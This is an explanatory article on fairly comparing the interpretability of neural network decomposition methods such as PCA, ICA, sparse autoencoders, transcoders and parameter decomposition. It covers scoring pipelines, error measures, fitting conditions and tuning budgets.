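# How to compare the interpretability of neural network decomposition methods fairly

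## What the methods produce and how interpretability is scored

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Even a small language model contains tens of millions of numbers set by training, with no record of what each one is for, so researchers usually begin by splitting the network into smaller parts and trying to understand those. A decomposition method is a procedure for splitting the network, and an unsupervised one doesn't need a list of concepts to look for.

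Each method returns a set of components, which may be single neurons, directions in the space of the network's internal values, or small pieces of a weight matrix. Researchers count a component as interpretable when a person can tell what it responds to, and they compare methods by scoring a sample of components from each. The comparison is hard because the components are different kinds of object and the numbers that come with them measure different things.

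### Inside a language model

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, revises that vector layer by layer, and uses the final version to predict the next token. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues built a four-layer model as a test case for *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), and each of its vectors has 768 entries. The values a model computes on a given text are its activations, which change with every input. Its weights are stored in matrices and stay fixed after training. Most of the model's computation consists of multiplying activations by these matrices.

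A standard layer has two sublayers, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron):

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attention}(x,\ \text{earlier tokens}), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while the MLP works on one token at a time. Both add their output to the token's vector, so at any depth the vector is the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of all earlier sublayers. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The equations omit the normalisation steps before each sublayer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defends this simplification on the ground that most of the normalisation folds into neighbouring weights.

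A method's site is the place in the network that the method reads from or reconstructs. An activation vector from the residual stream combines the contributions of many layers, while an MLP output contains the contribution of only one.

The MLP itself multiplies by a weight matrix, applies a simple function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

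The function σ may be ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, or a smoother function such as GELU. The outputs of σ are the neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues' model has 3,072 neurons in each layer.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Neurons are the natural place to start because σ acts on each one separately. The residual stream has no preferred axes, so nothing in the computation distinguishes its 200th entry from a mixture of the 200th and the 201st.

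Yet many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts each activate it strongly and intervening on those activations changes the model's behaviour for both concepts. For example, a neuron might activate strongly on both legal citations and bread recipes, and affect the model's behaviour on both. A description that mentioned only one of these concepts would fail to explain the neuron's response to the other.

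The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more properties of the input, called features, than it has dimensions, so the features' directions have to overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) discusses the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Neither feature is ever negative, and the network stores the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one. If only the first is present, at 0.8, the stored value is 0.8, and ReLU reads it back correctly. If only the second is present, at 0.5, the stored value is −0.5, and ReLU applied to the sign-flipped value returns 0.5. If both are present at those values, the stored value is 0.3 and both readings are wrong, but this seldom happens when features are rare. As the features become rarer, a ReLU decoder recovers nearly all the variance of both, whereas the best linear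 decoder recovers half.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that a network could keep its features on orthogonal directions that do not line up with the neuron axes. If this rotation is the only problem, a method that returns as many components as there are dimensions can in principle undo it, but if features outnumber dimensions, the method needs more components than dimensions.

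### Neurons and classical factorisations

The simplest decomposition takes the neurons as they are. The activity value of neuron *i*, the number that the method assigns to it at one token, is

$$a_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the *i*-th row of $W_1$. Nothing is optimised beyond the model's own training, and the neurons account for the MLP output exactly. The sign of the activity value depends on σ. ReLU neurons never go below zero, GELU neurons dip to about −0.17, and in the gated MLPs of many recent models the neurons take either sign.

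Three older statistical methods work on recorded activations. Researchers run the model over many tokens, collect the vectors from one site in a matrix X with one row per token, and look for a factorisation

$$X \approx S D$$

in which each row of D is a direction and each column of S holds the activity values of that direction on every token. The methods differ in what they demand of S and D. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* sets several of these constraints side by side, and *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) even fits k-means clustering into the scheme, as the case in which each sample has exactly one active component.

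Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the mean from the activations, then finds the orthogonal, unit-length directions ($DD^\top = I$) that minimise the squared error of the factorisation. These are the directions along which the activations vary most. A PCA score can be positive or negative and is almost never exactly zero.

Independent component analysis (ICA) replaces variance with another criterion. It first centres the activations and whitens them, which means transforming them so that every direction has variance one and no two coordinates correlate. With Z for the whitened data, it then looks for a rotation W:

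$$S = Z W^\top, \qquad W W^\top = I$$

and picks the one that makes the columns of S as far from a Gaussian bell curve as possible. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, give the intuition. A direction that responds to something specific stays near its average on most tokens and moves far from it on a few, and such a distribution is not Gaussian, whereas a typical random direction looks much more so. Because of the whitening, ICA scores come in standard deviations. They also carry a sign, and the two sides of one component can mean different things, which is why Liu and Han's annotators inspected both sides where needed. ICA cannot return more components than the site has dimensions.

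Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) minimises the squared error of $X \approx SD$ with every entry of S and D at or above zero, so that components can only add to each other and never cancel. That restriction suits counts or pixel brightness. Model activations contain negative numbers, and researchers therefore use semi-NMF, which keeps S non-negative and lets D take either sign. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) applies it to the hidden values of the MLP, where each direction amounts to a weighted group of neurons. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework* adds a penalty on large activity values. For a new input $x$ it computes them by solving a small optimisation problem:

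$$s(x) = \arg\min_{s \ge 0}\ \lVert x - D^\top s \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert s \rVert_1$$

where $\lVert s \rVert_1$ is the sum of the entries and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces that optimisation with a small network. An encoder computes the activity values in one step and a decoder rebuilds the activation vector from them:

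$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$, the reconstruction error plus a penalty that pushes most activity values to zero. The components are called latents (many papers say features). Each latent has an encoder row, which determines when it fires, and a decoder column, which is the direction it contributes. An SAE usually has many more latents than the site has dimensions, in line with the superposition hypothesis. Some versions replace the penalty with a cap on the number of nonzero activity values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, trained SAEs that keep only the 32 largest activity values on each token and set the others to zero, a rule known as TopK.

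A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder and a different target. It reads the input of an MLP sublayer and learns to produce the output of that sublayer:

$$\text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}} \approx \text{MLP}(x)$$

with the loss $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, put it, the training objective is the only difference from an SAE. But it changes what a component is. An SAE latent describes one site. The encoder of a transcoder latent belongs to the MLP's input and its decoder to the MLP's output, so the latent stands for a step of computation.

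The transcoder just described is a per-layer transcoder, one for each MLP. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) contrasts it with the cross-layer transcoder, whose latents read at one layer and help to predict the outputs of all the MLPs from there on. In the version of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the latents at layer ℓ and the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output are

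$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero and leaves larger values unchanged. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a penalty on each latent's activity multiplied by the length of its decoder vectors. The penalty levels off as this product grows, so it rises little when an already strongly active latent becomes more active. In a model with four MLPs, a latent at the first layer has four decoder vectors and a latent at the last layer has one.

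### Parameter decomposition

All the methods so far describe activations, or the steps between them. Parameter decomposition splits the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, and the method of 2026 makes the leftover explicit:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each term $u_c v_c^\top$ is a subcomponent. It takes the dot product of $v_c$ with an activation vector $x$ and multiplies $u_c$ by the result. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns. The remainder Δ makes the sum exactly equal to the matrix, and training keeps Δ small.

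A matrix can be written as such a sum in infinitely many ways. The training objective favours sums in which the model's output on any given token depends on as few subcomponents as possible. A small network, trained alongside, predicts a causal importance *g* between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each token. During training, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a number drawn from between *g* and 1, and penalises any change in the model's predictions. A subcomponent with *g* = 1 therefore always keeps its full strength. Any selection of subcomponents with *g* = 0 may be shrunk by any amount or removed, and the output should stay the same. A further penalty pushes all the causal importances down, because otherwise the small network could satisfy the objective by predicting 1 everywhere. The 2026 method adds multipliers chosen adversarially to change the predictions as much as possible,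 and a penalty on subcomponents that are important on many tokens.

This leaves two candidates for the activity value, the causal importance and what Bushnaq and colleagues call the subcomponent activation, which is the dot product scaled by the length of the output vector, $\lVert u_c \rVert\,(v_c \cdot x)$. The two can differ. If a subcomponent interacts strongly with the activations at its own layer but later computation suppresses its effect, its activation is large and its causal importance is close to zero. Causal importance also has no sign. Bushnaq and colleagues found some evidence that some subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations, one when the dot product was strongly positive and one when it was strongly negative. Sorting examples by causal importance would mix the two.

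### The components side by side

| Method | One component | Activity value | What the fit reconstructs | What makes the result sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | One hidden unit of an MLP | From zero up with ReLU, from about −0.17 up with GELU, either sign in gated MLPs | Nothing; neurons are the model's own computation | Only the model's own nonlinearity |
| PCA | One of a set of orthogonal directions | Any number, either sign | Activations at one site | Nothing |
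| ICA | A direction with a strongly non-Gaussian distribution | Any number, either sign, in standard deviations | Whitened activations at one site | No explicit term; the criterion favours a few extreme values |
| Semi-NMF | A direction with non-negative coefficients | From zero up | Activations at one site | Non-negativity, often with a penalty |
| Sparse autoencoder | A latent with one encoder and one decoder vector | From zero up | The activations that it reads | A penalty on activity or a cap on the number active |
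| Per-layer transcoder | A latent that reads an MLP's input and writes to its output | From zero up | The output of one MLP | A penalty on activity or a cap on the number active |
| Cross-layer transcoder | A latent with a decoder vector for its own layer and each later one | Zero, or any value above a threshold | The outputs of all MLPs jointly | A penalty on activity times decoder length |
| Parameter decomposition | A rank-one piece of a weight matrix | Causal importance from 0 to 1, or an activation of either sign | The weights and the model's final output | A penalty on causal importance |

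No two kinds of activity value in the third column share a unit. Suppose that on one token an ICA component has the value −4, a transcoder latent 22 and a subcomponent a causal importance of 0.6. The −4 means that the ICA component is four standard deviations below its mean. The 22 multiplies a decoder vector, so it is hard to interpret without knowing that vector's length. The 0.6 is an estimate that the subcomponent could be reduced to 60 per cent of its strength, but no further, while preserving the output. Asking which of the three is most active therefore makes no sense. Zero also has different meanings, since a latent at zero is off while an ICA component at zero is at its average. Any claim that components of two methods "fire" on the same share of tokens therefore depends on the rescaling and thresholds chosen.

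The fourth column creates a separate problem, because a method can be judged only on how well it reproduces what it was designed to reproduce.

### Measures of size and error

Three measures describe a decomposition before anyone asks whether its components are interpretable.

L0 is the average number of components that fire on a token. It equals the sum of the components' firing densities, where a component's firing density is the share of tokens on which it fires. For example, an SAE with 16,384 latents that each fire on 0.2 per cent of tokens on average has an L0 of about 33. Reporting L0 requires a threshold for firing and a statement of which parts of the network the figure covers. Paulo and Belrose's cap of 32 applies to one site, while the 205 subcomponents per token that Bushnaq and colleagues count are spread over all 24 matrices that they decomposed.

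Reconstruction error is the distance between a method's output and the activations it was meant to reproduce. Researchers often divide it by the variance of those activations, which gives the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_t \lVert y_t - \hat{y}_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert y_t - \bar{y} \rVert^2}$$

Here $y_t$ is the target at token *t*, $\hat{y}_t$ is its reconstruction and $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the targets. If the average squared distance is 50 between the targets and their mean, and 10 between the targets and their reconstructions, the fraction is 0.2. This would leave unexplained a fifth of the variance of everything the model has accumulated so far for an SAE on the residual stream, but a fifth of the variance of one MLP's output for a transcoder. Parameter decomposition has no activation target, so the measure does not apply to it without a further convention.

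Behavioural error is the change in the model's predictions when a decomposition replaces the original computation. Dunefsky and colleagues describe the standard procedure for transcoders, which is to run the original model on a large text, record its cross-entropy loss, run it on the same text with the transcoder in place of the MLP, and take the difference between the two losses. Cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The alternative is the KL divergence, which compares the two sets of predicted probabilities directly and ignores which token came next.

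If the original model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the substituted model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3), or about 0.027. If the first token comes next, the loss rises by 0.154. If the second comes next, the loss falls by 0.405, even though the substitution has altered the model. The KL divergence is the average of these changes, weighted by the original model's probabilities, and it cannot be negative. Added loss can hide changes that happen to help, which is a reason to report both added loss and KL divergence.

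A decomposition may also have more than one behavioural error. In Bushnaq and colleagues' experiment, the original model had a loss of 2.71. The loss was 2.72 with the remainder Δ left out and every subcomponent at full strength, and 2.99 when they multiplied each subcomponent by its causal importance. The added loss is therefore 0.01 or 0.28, and only the second measures whether the subcomponents marked as unimportant can be removed.

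### Two ways to score interpretability

None of these measures show whether a person could understand a component. To find out, evaluators run the model on a body of text, record where each component fires, and test whether those places have something in common. The pipeline is the whole process, from choosing the text to computing the final score. Two procedures are most common.

In the older procedure, one language model, the explainer, reads passages on which the component fires and writes a short description. Another model, the judge, uses the description to predict where the component will fire in new passages. The score is the agreement between these predictions and the recorded activity values. For example, Dunefsky and colleagues found a transcoder latent in GPT-2 small that appears to respond to fragments of mainly Polish surnames, such as "kowski" and "owsky". If a judge were given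 the description "Polish surnames" and 20 new passages, half of which make the latent fire, and classified 17 of the 20 correctly, the score would be 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Variants differ in what the judge predicts, from the exact strength at each token to a yes or no for a whole passage.

The intruder test doesn't use the description. In Paulo and Belrose's version, the judge sees five short passages and picks the odd one out. The component fires about equally strongly in four of them, which come from the same tenth of its activity range. The fifth, the intruder, makes other components fire but not this one. Highlights mark the tokens where the component fires in the four passages and random tokens in the intruder, so that a lack of highlights doesn't give it away. Guessing succeeds 20 per cent of the time. A component's score is the judge's share of correct answers, averaged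 over the tenths of the range. The idea comes from tests of topic models in which people had to find the word that did not belong.

Paulo and Belrose prefer the intruder test because using a description adds prompts and settings that affect the score, and because it relies on the component's meaning fitting into a short phrase. A person may see at once what four passages share and still struggle to name it. However, researchers often want a description, and the intruder test does not produce one. As described here, both procedures test only when a component fires, not how it affects the model's output.

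Neither intruder detection nor explanation scoring measures polysemanticity directly. Suppose a component fires equally often on two unrelated topics, and a judge recognises topics perfectly and picks the passage whose topic no other passage shares. The four genuine passages all come from one topic with probability 1/8 and split two and two with probability 3/8. In both cases the intruder is the only unmatched passage, so the judge finds it. With probability 1/2 they split three and one, which leaves two unmatched passages, and the judge has to guess between them. The judge therefore succeeds in 1/8 + 3/8 + 1/4, or 75 per cent, of trials. The same component can score even higher under explanation scoring, because an explainer that has seen both topics can write "either one or the other".

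## Fitting every method to the same model, location and data

A badly fitted method can score low for reasons unrelated to the kind of component it returns. A fair fit starts from the question the comparison should answer, because that determines which sites and methods are eligible.

### Choosing the question and the site

If the question is what information a model holds at a certain depth, any method that describes activations at one site can be included in the comparison, such as PCA, ICA, semi-NMF and SAEs on the residual stream. A transcoder suits this question poorly because it is trained to predict the MLP's output, so its latents need not keep information that the MLP ignores.

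If the question is how a layer computes something, the transcoder has an advantage that no interpretability score measures. Take a latent *i* at one layer and a latent *j* at a later layer, both active on the same token. Dunefsky and colleagues show that the direct contribution of *i* to the input of *j* is

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

where $z_i$ is the activity value of *i*, $d_i$ is its decoder vector and $e_j$ is the encoder vector of *j*. The dot product depends only on the weights. If it equals 0.05, latent *i* contributes 1.1 when its activity value is 22 and 0.5 when its activity value is 10, whatever the text. With SAEs before and after an MLP, the effect of one latent on another passes through the MLP's own nonlinearity, so the multiplier changes from token to token. An experiment on one sentence might show that a latent for Polish surnames drives a later latent, and leave open whether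 English surnames would drive it too. Shi and colleagues point out that the fixed multiplier belongs to the transcoder, and holds for the original model only as far as the transcoder approximates the MLP well.

Other comparisons look for features that serve a known task. These comparisons can include methods that use labels, and the fitting text can come from the task. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov, Lange and Nanda on sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives something. SAEs trained on such sentences did nearly as well as a dictionary built from the task's known attributes, on tests that included whether editing two latents could control the model's answer. SAEs trained on general text did worse on every test. But Makelov and colleagues had also searched more widely for good settings for the task-specific SAEs, so the choice of text may not explain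 the whole gap.

Parameter decomposition usually covers many matrices at once. A comparison at a single MLP would use only the subcomponents of that MLP's matrices, even though the method fitted them jointly with those of all the other matrices.

### What to hold fixed

All methods need to be fitted to the same checkpoint of the same model, since further training changes the activations. The location also needs an exact definition, because the same name can refer to different vectors. Liu and Han note that for the last layer of GPT-2 Small, the widely used Hugging Face software returns vectors that have already been through the model's final normalisation, unlike those of earlier layers, so they used the last layer's raw output instead. Dunefsky and colleagues mention that in Pythia, a family of open research models, attention and the MLP work in parallel on the same vector. The "MLP input"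 at a given layer therefore includes that layer's attention output in GPT-2 but not in Pythia.

The methods should also learn from the same text. The amount of text used in published work varies widely. Liu and Han fitted ICA to one million activations per residual-stream layer. The SAEs they compared it with included Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, in which each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. If a property of text appears once in 100,000 tokens, a sample of one million tokens contains about ten examples and a sample of eight billion contains about 80,000. A method fitted to the smaller sample has little chance of finding that property, however good the method is.

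Training every method on the same number of tokens is not always fair, because methods can need different amounts of data. At a site with 768 dimensions, ICA estimates a rotation of about 590,000 numbers, while an SAE with 16,384 latents has about 25 million weights and probably needs more data. Refitting each method on half and twice the data is a better check. If a method's components and scores hardly change, the original amount was enough.

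Passage length also matters. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, 2025) fitted sparse replacements for MLPs on passages of 128 tokens, while Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, 2025) used passages of 2,049. A method fitted on the shorter passages cannot learn a component that depends on something 500 tokens earlier.

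Preprocessing is harder to equalise, because different methods need different preprocessing. A few tokens in a language model have activation vectors far longer than the rest. If 999 tokens have vectors of length 10 and one has a vector of length 300, that one token supplies 47 per cent of the total squared length that a squared-error method works with. Dividing every vector by its own length, which is called row normalisation, cuts that share to 0.1 per cent. It also discards the lengths, which may carry information, and errors measured on normalised vectors are not comparable with errors measured on raw ones. It seems fair to let each method use the preprocessing that suits it, as long as the evaluators convert its output back to the original scale before measuring error.

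### One layer, two fitting problems

An SAE on MLP outputs and a transcoder for the same MLP can share the model, layer, text, number of latents and target but still solve different problems. Write $x$ for the MLP's input and $y$ for its output. The SAE's input is its target, $y$, so it only has to find a sparse code for $y$. The transcoder has to predict $y$ from $x$, so it must learn which properties of $x$ lead to which outputs. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) explains the difference this way, and also found that transcoders were better at recovering the known features of an artificial model.

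The difference between the two tasks is clearest when nothing limits the number of active latents. An SAE with twice as many latents as the site has dimensions could then copy $y$ exactly, using one latent for the positive part of each coordinate and one for the negative part. The transcoder would still have to approximate a nonlinear function. So a higher reconstruction error at the same L0 doesn't show that a transcoder is the worse decomposition.

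The latents can also mean different things. If an MLP produces the same output for a date in a legal citation and a date in a news report, SAE latents fire identically for both because they depend only on that output, while a transcoder can have a separate latent for each context. If an MLP computes whether exactly one of two conditions holds, a single direction in $y$ can express the result, and a single SAE latent can read it. But if $x$ represents the two conditions as separate directions, a transcoder needs at least two latents, because any weighted sum that passes the threshold for each condition alone also passes it for both together. Judges may find either arrangement easier to describe, depending on the case.

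An alternative is to train the SAE on the MLP's input. Dunefsky and colleagues did this in their interpretability test because only the encoder determines when a latent fires, and both encoders then receive the same vectors. But the SAE then reconstructs $x$ while the transcoder reconstructs $y$, since an SAE can't share both the transcoder's input and its target.

### The published rankings

Dunefsky and colleagues took 50 random transcoder latents and 50 random SAE latents from layer 15 of Pythia-410M, shuffled them, and read the passages on which each fired most strongly without knowing which method it came from. They found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents. Random sampling alone would typically produce a difference of about that size between two equally interpretable methods. The methods differed more in how many of these interpretable latents seemed to fire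 on one particular token regardless of context, with 16 from the SAE and 6 from the transcoder. Excluding those leaves 35 transcoder latents and 22 SAE latents.

Paulo and colleagues trained the SAE on MLP outputs and found a much larger gap. Llama 3.1 70B was both explainer and judge for about 500 latents per method. On Pythia-160M, with 32,768 latents and 32 of them active on each token, the judge was 70.2 per cent accurate for the SAE and 78.7 per cent accurate for the transcoder when deciding whether a latent fired in a passage. In a variant called fuzzing, where the judge decides whether highlighted tokens are the ones on which the latent fired, accuracy was 74.6 per cent for the SAE and 85.4 per cent for the transcoder.

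The SAE, however, had the lower behavioural error. Substituting it raised the model's loss by 1.10 per cent, compared with 1.23 per cent for the transcoder. With 64 active latents, the increases were 0.79 and 1.46 per cent respectively. Oddly, the transcoder got worse when twice as many latents could be active, so at least one of the two transcoders may have trained badly.

The main proposal of Paulo and colleagues is the skip transcoder, which adds a linear term:

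$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1 x + b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

With 32 active latents, the skip transcoder reduced the added loss on Pythia-160M to 0.73 per cent and scored slightly above the plain transcoder. It also beat the SAE on both interpretability and loss on Pythia-410M, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, though no plain transcoder results are reported for those three models. The comparison may not be like for like, because the linear term produces part of the MLP's output, which no latent accounts for and no judge scores. An evaluator could offset this by finding the best linear prediction of $y$ from $x$, subtracting it from $y$, and fitting the SAE to the remainder.

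Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders were equal to or better than MLP-output SAEs in the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity in three models smaller than Gemma 2 2B, and that the gap widened as the models grew. But according to Shi and colleagues, the 2024 Gemma Scope release reports that transcoders were strictly worse on this trade-off at six layers of Gemma 2 2B.

| Comparison | Model | Measure | Ranking |
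|---|---|---|---|
| Dunefsky and colleagues, SAE on MLP input | Pythia-410M | Blind human reading | Nearly equal |
| Dunefsky and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B | Added loss at a given L0 | Transcoder equal or better |
| Gemma Scope release, SAE on MLP output | Gemma 2 2B | Fidelity at a given sparsity | SAE better |
| Paulo and colleagues, SAE on MLP output | Pythia-160M | Scores of written descriptions | Transcoder better by 8 to 12 points |
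| Paulo and colleagues, SAE on MLP output | Pythia-160M | Added loss | Skip transcoder best, then SAE, then plain transcoder |

The results conflict directly on fidelity. In both interpretability tests the transcoder matched or beat the SAE, but one gap was much larger than the other. The tests used different SAE sites, raters and example passages, any of which could explain that difference. The fidelity results come from different models and training recipes. Dunefsky and colleagues used a penalty on activity, Paulo and colleagues used TopK, and Gemma Scope used JumpReLU. Tuning effort may also have differed. Shi and colleagues note that Dunefsky's team acknowledged that tuning their own method could have favoured it, and the Gemma Scope release lists tuning among the possible reasons for the disagreement.

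### ICA as an underfitted baseline

Researchers are most likely to put unequal effort into the methods they compare when one is included only as a baseline. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) compared SAE latents in the residual stream with PCA and ICA components, random directions and the original axes, using 150 components per method. The SAE latents had the highest explanation scores overall, but their lead shrank in deeper layers. ICA was the best alternative and scored about the same as the SAE at layer 4.

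Cunningham and colleagues fitted PCA to as much data as their SAEs, but they gave ICA less because it converged slowly. ICA got about 4 million activations from the residual stream and 1 million from the MLPs, while the SAEs got 5 to 50 million. Liu and Han add that the ICA baseline used scikit-learn's standard implementation, which ran on CPUs without optimisation.

That implementation uses an algorithm called FastICA, which starts from whitened activations and adjusts the rotation *W* step by step. After each step it measures how far every component's direction has turned:

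$$\text{LIM}_j = 1 - \lvert\, w_j^{\text{new}} \cdot w_j^{\text{old}} \,\rvert$$

The vectors have length one, so a value of zero means that the direction did not change, except possibly in sign. FastICA normally counts as converged when the largest of these values falls below a threshold, so one component that keeps oscillating is enough to make a whole layer count as not converged. Liu and Han set the threshold at 0.0001, which corresponds to a turn of about 0.8 degrees.

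Liu and Han moved the computation to graphics processors and made two changes that affect which layers pass. They normalised the rows before fitting, and they added a fallback rule that accepts a layer if 95 per cent of its components meet the threshold. GPT-2 Small has 768 components per layer, so a layer can pass while about 38 of them are still moving. Liu and Han flag those components as unstable. The table gives the number of layers that passed, out of 12.

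| Activations per layer | Raw, strict rule | Normalised, strict rule | Raw, with fallback | Normalised, with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

With one million activations, normalisation and the fallback rule together raise the number of accepted layers from 2 to 10. Normalisation alone raises it to 8, and the fallback rule alone raises it to 6. The separate gains of 6 and 4 add up to more than the joint gain of 8, presumably because either change is enough for some layers. Averaged over the two possible orders of adding the changes, normalisation accounts for 5 of the added layers and the fallback rule for 3. Only normalisation makes the fit more stable. The fallback rule relaxes the standard, and the layers it admits still contain components that have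 not settled.

When a layer fails both rules, the pipeline halves the number of components, from 768 to 384 and if necessary down to a minimum of 16, and tries again. This further step, adaptive refitting, gives a usable fit but leaves ICA with fewer components in that layer. It does not contribute to the rise from 2 to 10.

The gain also depends heavily on the sample size. With 100,000 activations, normalisation doesn't increase the number of layers that pass either rule, although it reduces the number of iterations. Raw activations pass the strict rule in seven layers at that size and in only two with a million. Liu and Han give one count per setting, so it is unclear how much the counts vary between random starting points. Convergence also doesn't guarantee good components. Nine layers pass with a sample of 1,000 activations, but that is barely more than the number of dimensions, so the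 fitted directions must depend strongly on which tokens are in the sample.

These results make it plausible that ICA was underfitted in 2023, but they come from a different model and do not prove it. A direct test would use the new procedure to fit ICA to the activations that Cunningham and colleagues used, then score it with their original pipeline. Liu and Han's ICA was competitive with public SAEs on other models and benchmarks.

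Even a well-fitted baseline can lose because the comparison restricts it more than the other methods. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) compared SAEs with PCA, ICA and NMF on vectors that summarise satellite images in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, and matched the methods on L0. Their main SAEs had 1,024 latents and could use a different set of about 16 for each pixel. PCA had to use the same 16 leading components for every pixel, although 64 were available for one of the datasets. Letting PCA keep its 16 largest scores at each pixel would also match L0, and could only lower its error. The SAEs might still have won, but by a smaller margin.

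### How much tuning each method should get

Researchers can equalise compute, tuning trials or expert effort, and each choice favours some methods over others.

Equal compute is the natural basis for comparison when picking a method on a fixed budget, but it favours methods that need little compute to fit. An SAE held to ICA's budget may remain undertrained, while ICA would gain little from an SAE's budget because it can return at most one component per dimension. The ranking can also depend on whether the methods are matched on components or compute. Shi and colleagues give the example of the crosscoder, a relative of the SAE whose latents read from and write to several layers. On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder reached a lower loss than per-layer SAEs with the same total number of latents. At large compute budgets, however, it needed about twice as much compute as the SAEs to reach the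 same loss.

Giving every method the same number of tuning trials favours methods with few settings. Twenty trials are more than PCA can use, and they allow a fine search over the learning rate of a TopK SAE whose cap is already fixed. A method with five settings would need 32 trials to test every combination of two values per setting. Some studies avoid this problem by using the same training settings for every method. Oldfield and colleagues trained all their sparse layers on 480 million tokens with a learning rate of 0.0001. This rules out selective tuning, but it favours whichever method works best at that rate.

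Running more tuning trials can also raise a score by luck. Suppose 20 settings of a method are equally good, and the measured interpretability score of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the 20 will score about 3.7 points too high on average, whereas a baseline that runs once has no such upward bias. Scoring the winning setting again on fresh components removes the advantage. It also helps to tune on something other than interpretability, such as reconstruction error at a given L0, or behavioural error for parameter decomposition.

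Expert effort is the hardest of the three to measure, and the ICA case suggests it can matter a great deal. Row normalisation is a single division per token, yet at one million activations it quadrupled the number of layers that passed the strict rule. People who work on a method are more likely to look for such a fix than people who use it only as a baseline. One remedy is to have an advocate of each method tune it towards a target that everyone agrees on beforehand, until further trials stop helping. The evaluators can then publish each method's number of trials, search ranges and compute, along with the share of components that failed to converge or never fired.

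If that is impractical, researchers can tune the baseline further and check whether the gap narrows. If a new method leads by 8 points and another 20 trials on the baseline reduce the lead to 3, most of the original lead came from unequal tuning, and the remaining 3 points may shrink with more trials.

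## Matching the number and size of the components

A decomposition with more components, or with more of them active at once, usually reproduces the model better. Its components also tend to be narrower, which can make them easier to describe. Comparing a large decomposition from one method with a small one from another therefore mixes the effect of the method with the effect of size. To avoid this, evaluators hold some quantity, called a budget, equal across methods. There are at least five possible budgets, and the choice of budget can change how the same decompositions rank.

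### Counting components

Dictionary width is the number of components a method has available. It is the easiest quantity to match, but it includes components the method never uses, so matching it favours methods that use all of theirs. In a model with residual width 768, matching the width of PCA or ICA would limit an SAE to 768 latents, far fewer than usual. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), an early work on parameter decomposition, points out that transcoders have no upper limit on their number of latents, so there is no natural maximum width to match either.

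Another option is to count the components in use, meaning those that fire at least once in a stated amount of text. This counts a component that fires once in a million tokens the same as one that fires on half of them, and it favours methods that merge unrelated functions. Bushnaq and colleagues mention a theoretical toy model with 64 small circuits, of which only one runs at a time. The circuits fall into eight groups of eight, and the circuits in each group add up to a single rank-one matrix. A decomposition can therefore use one subcomponent per group, which reduces the number in use from 64 to eight and keeps L0 at 1, although each subcomponent now implements eight circuits. The penalty on frequently important subcomponents is meant to discourage such merging.

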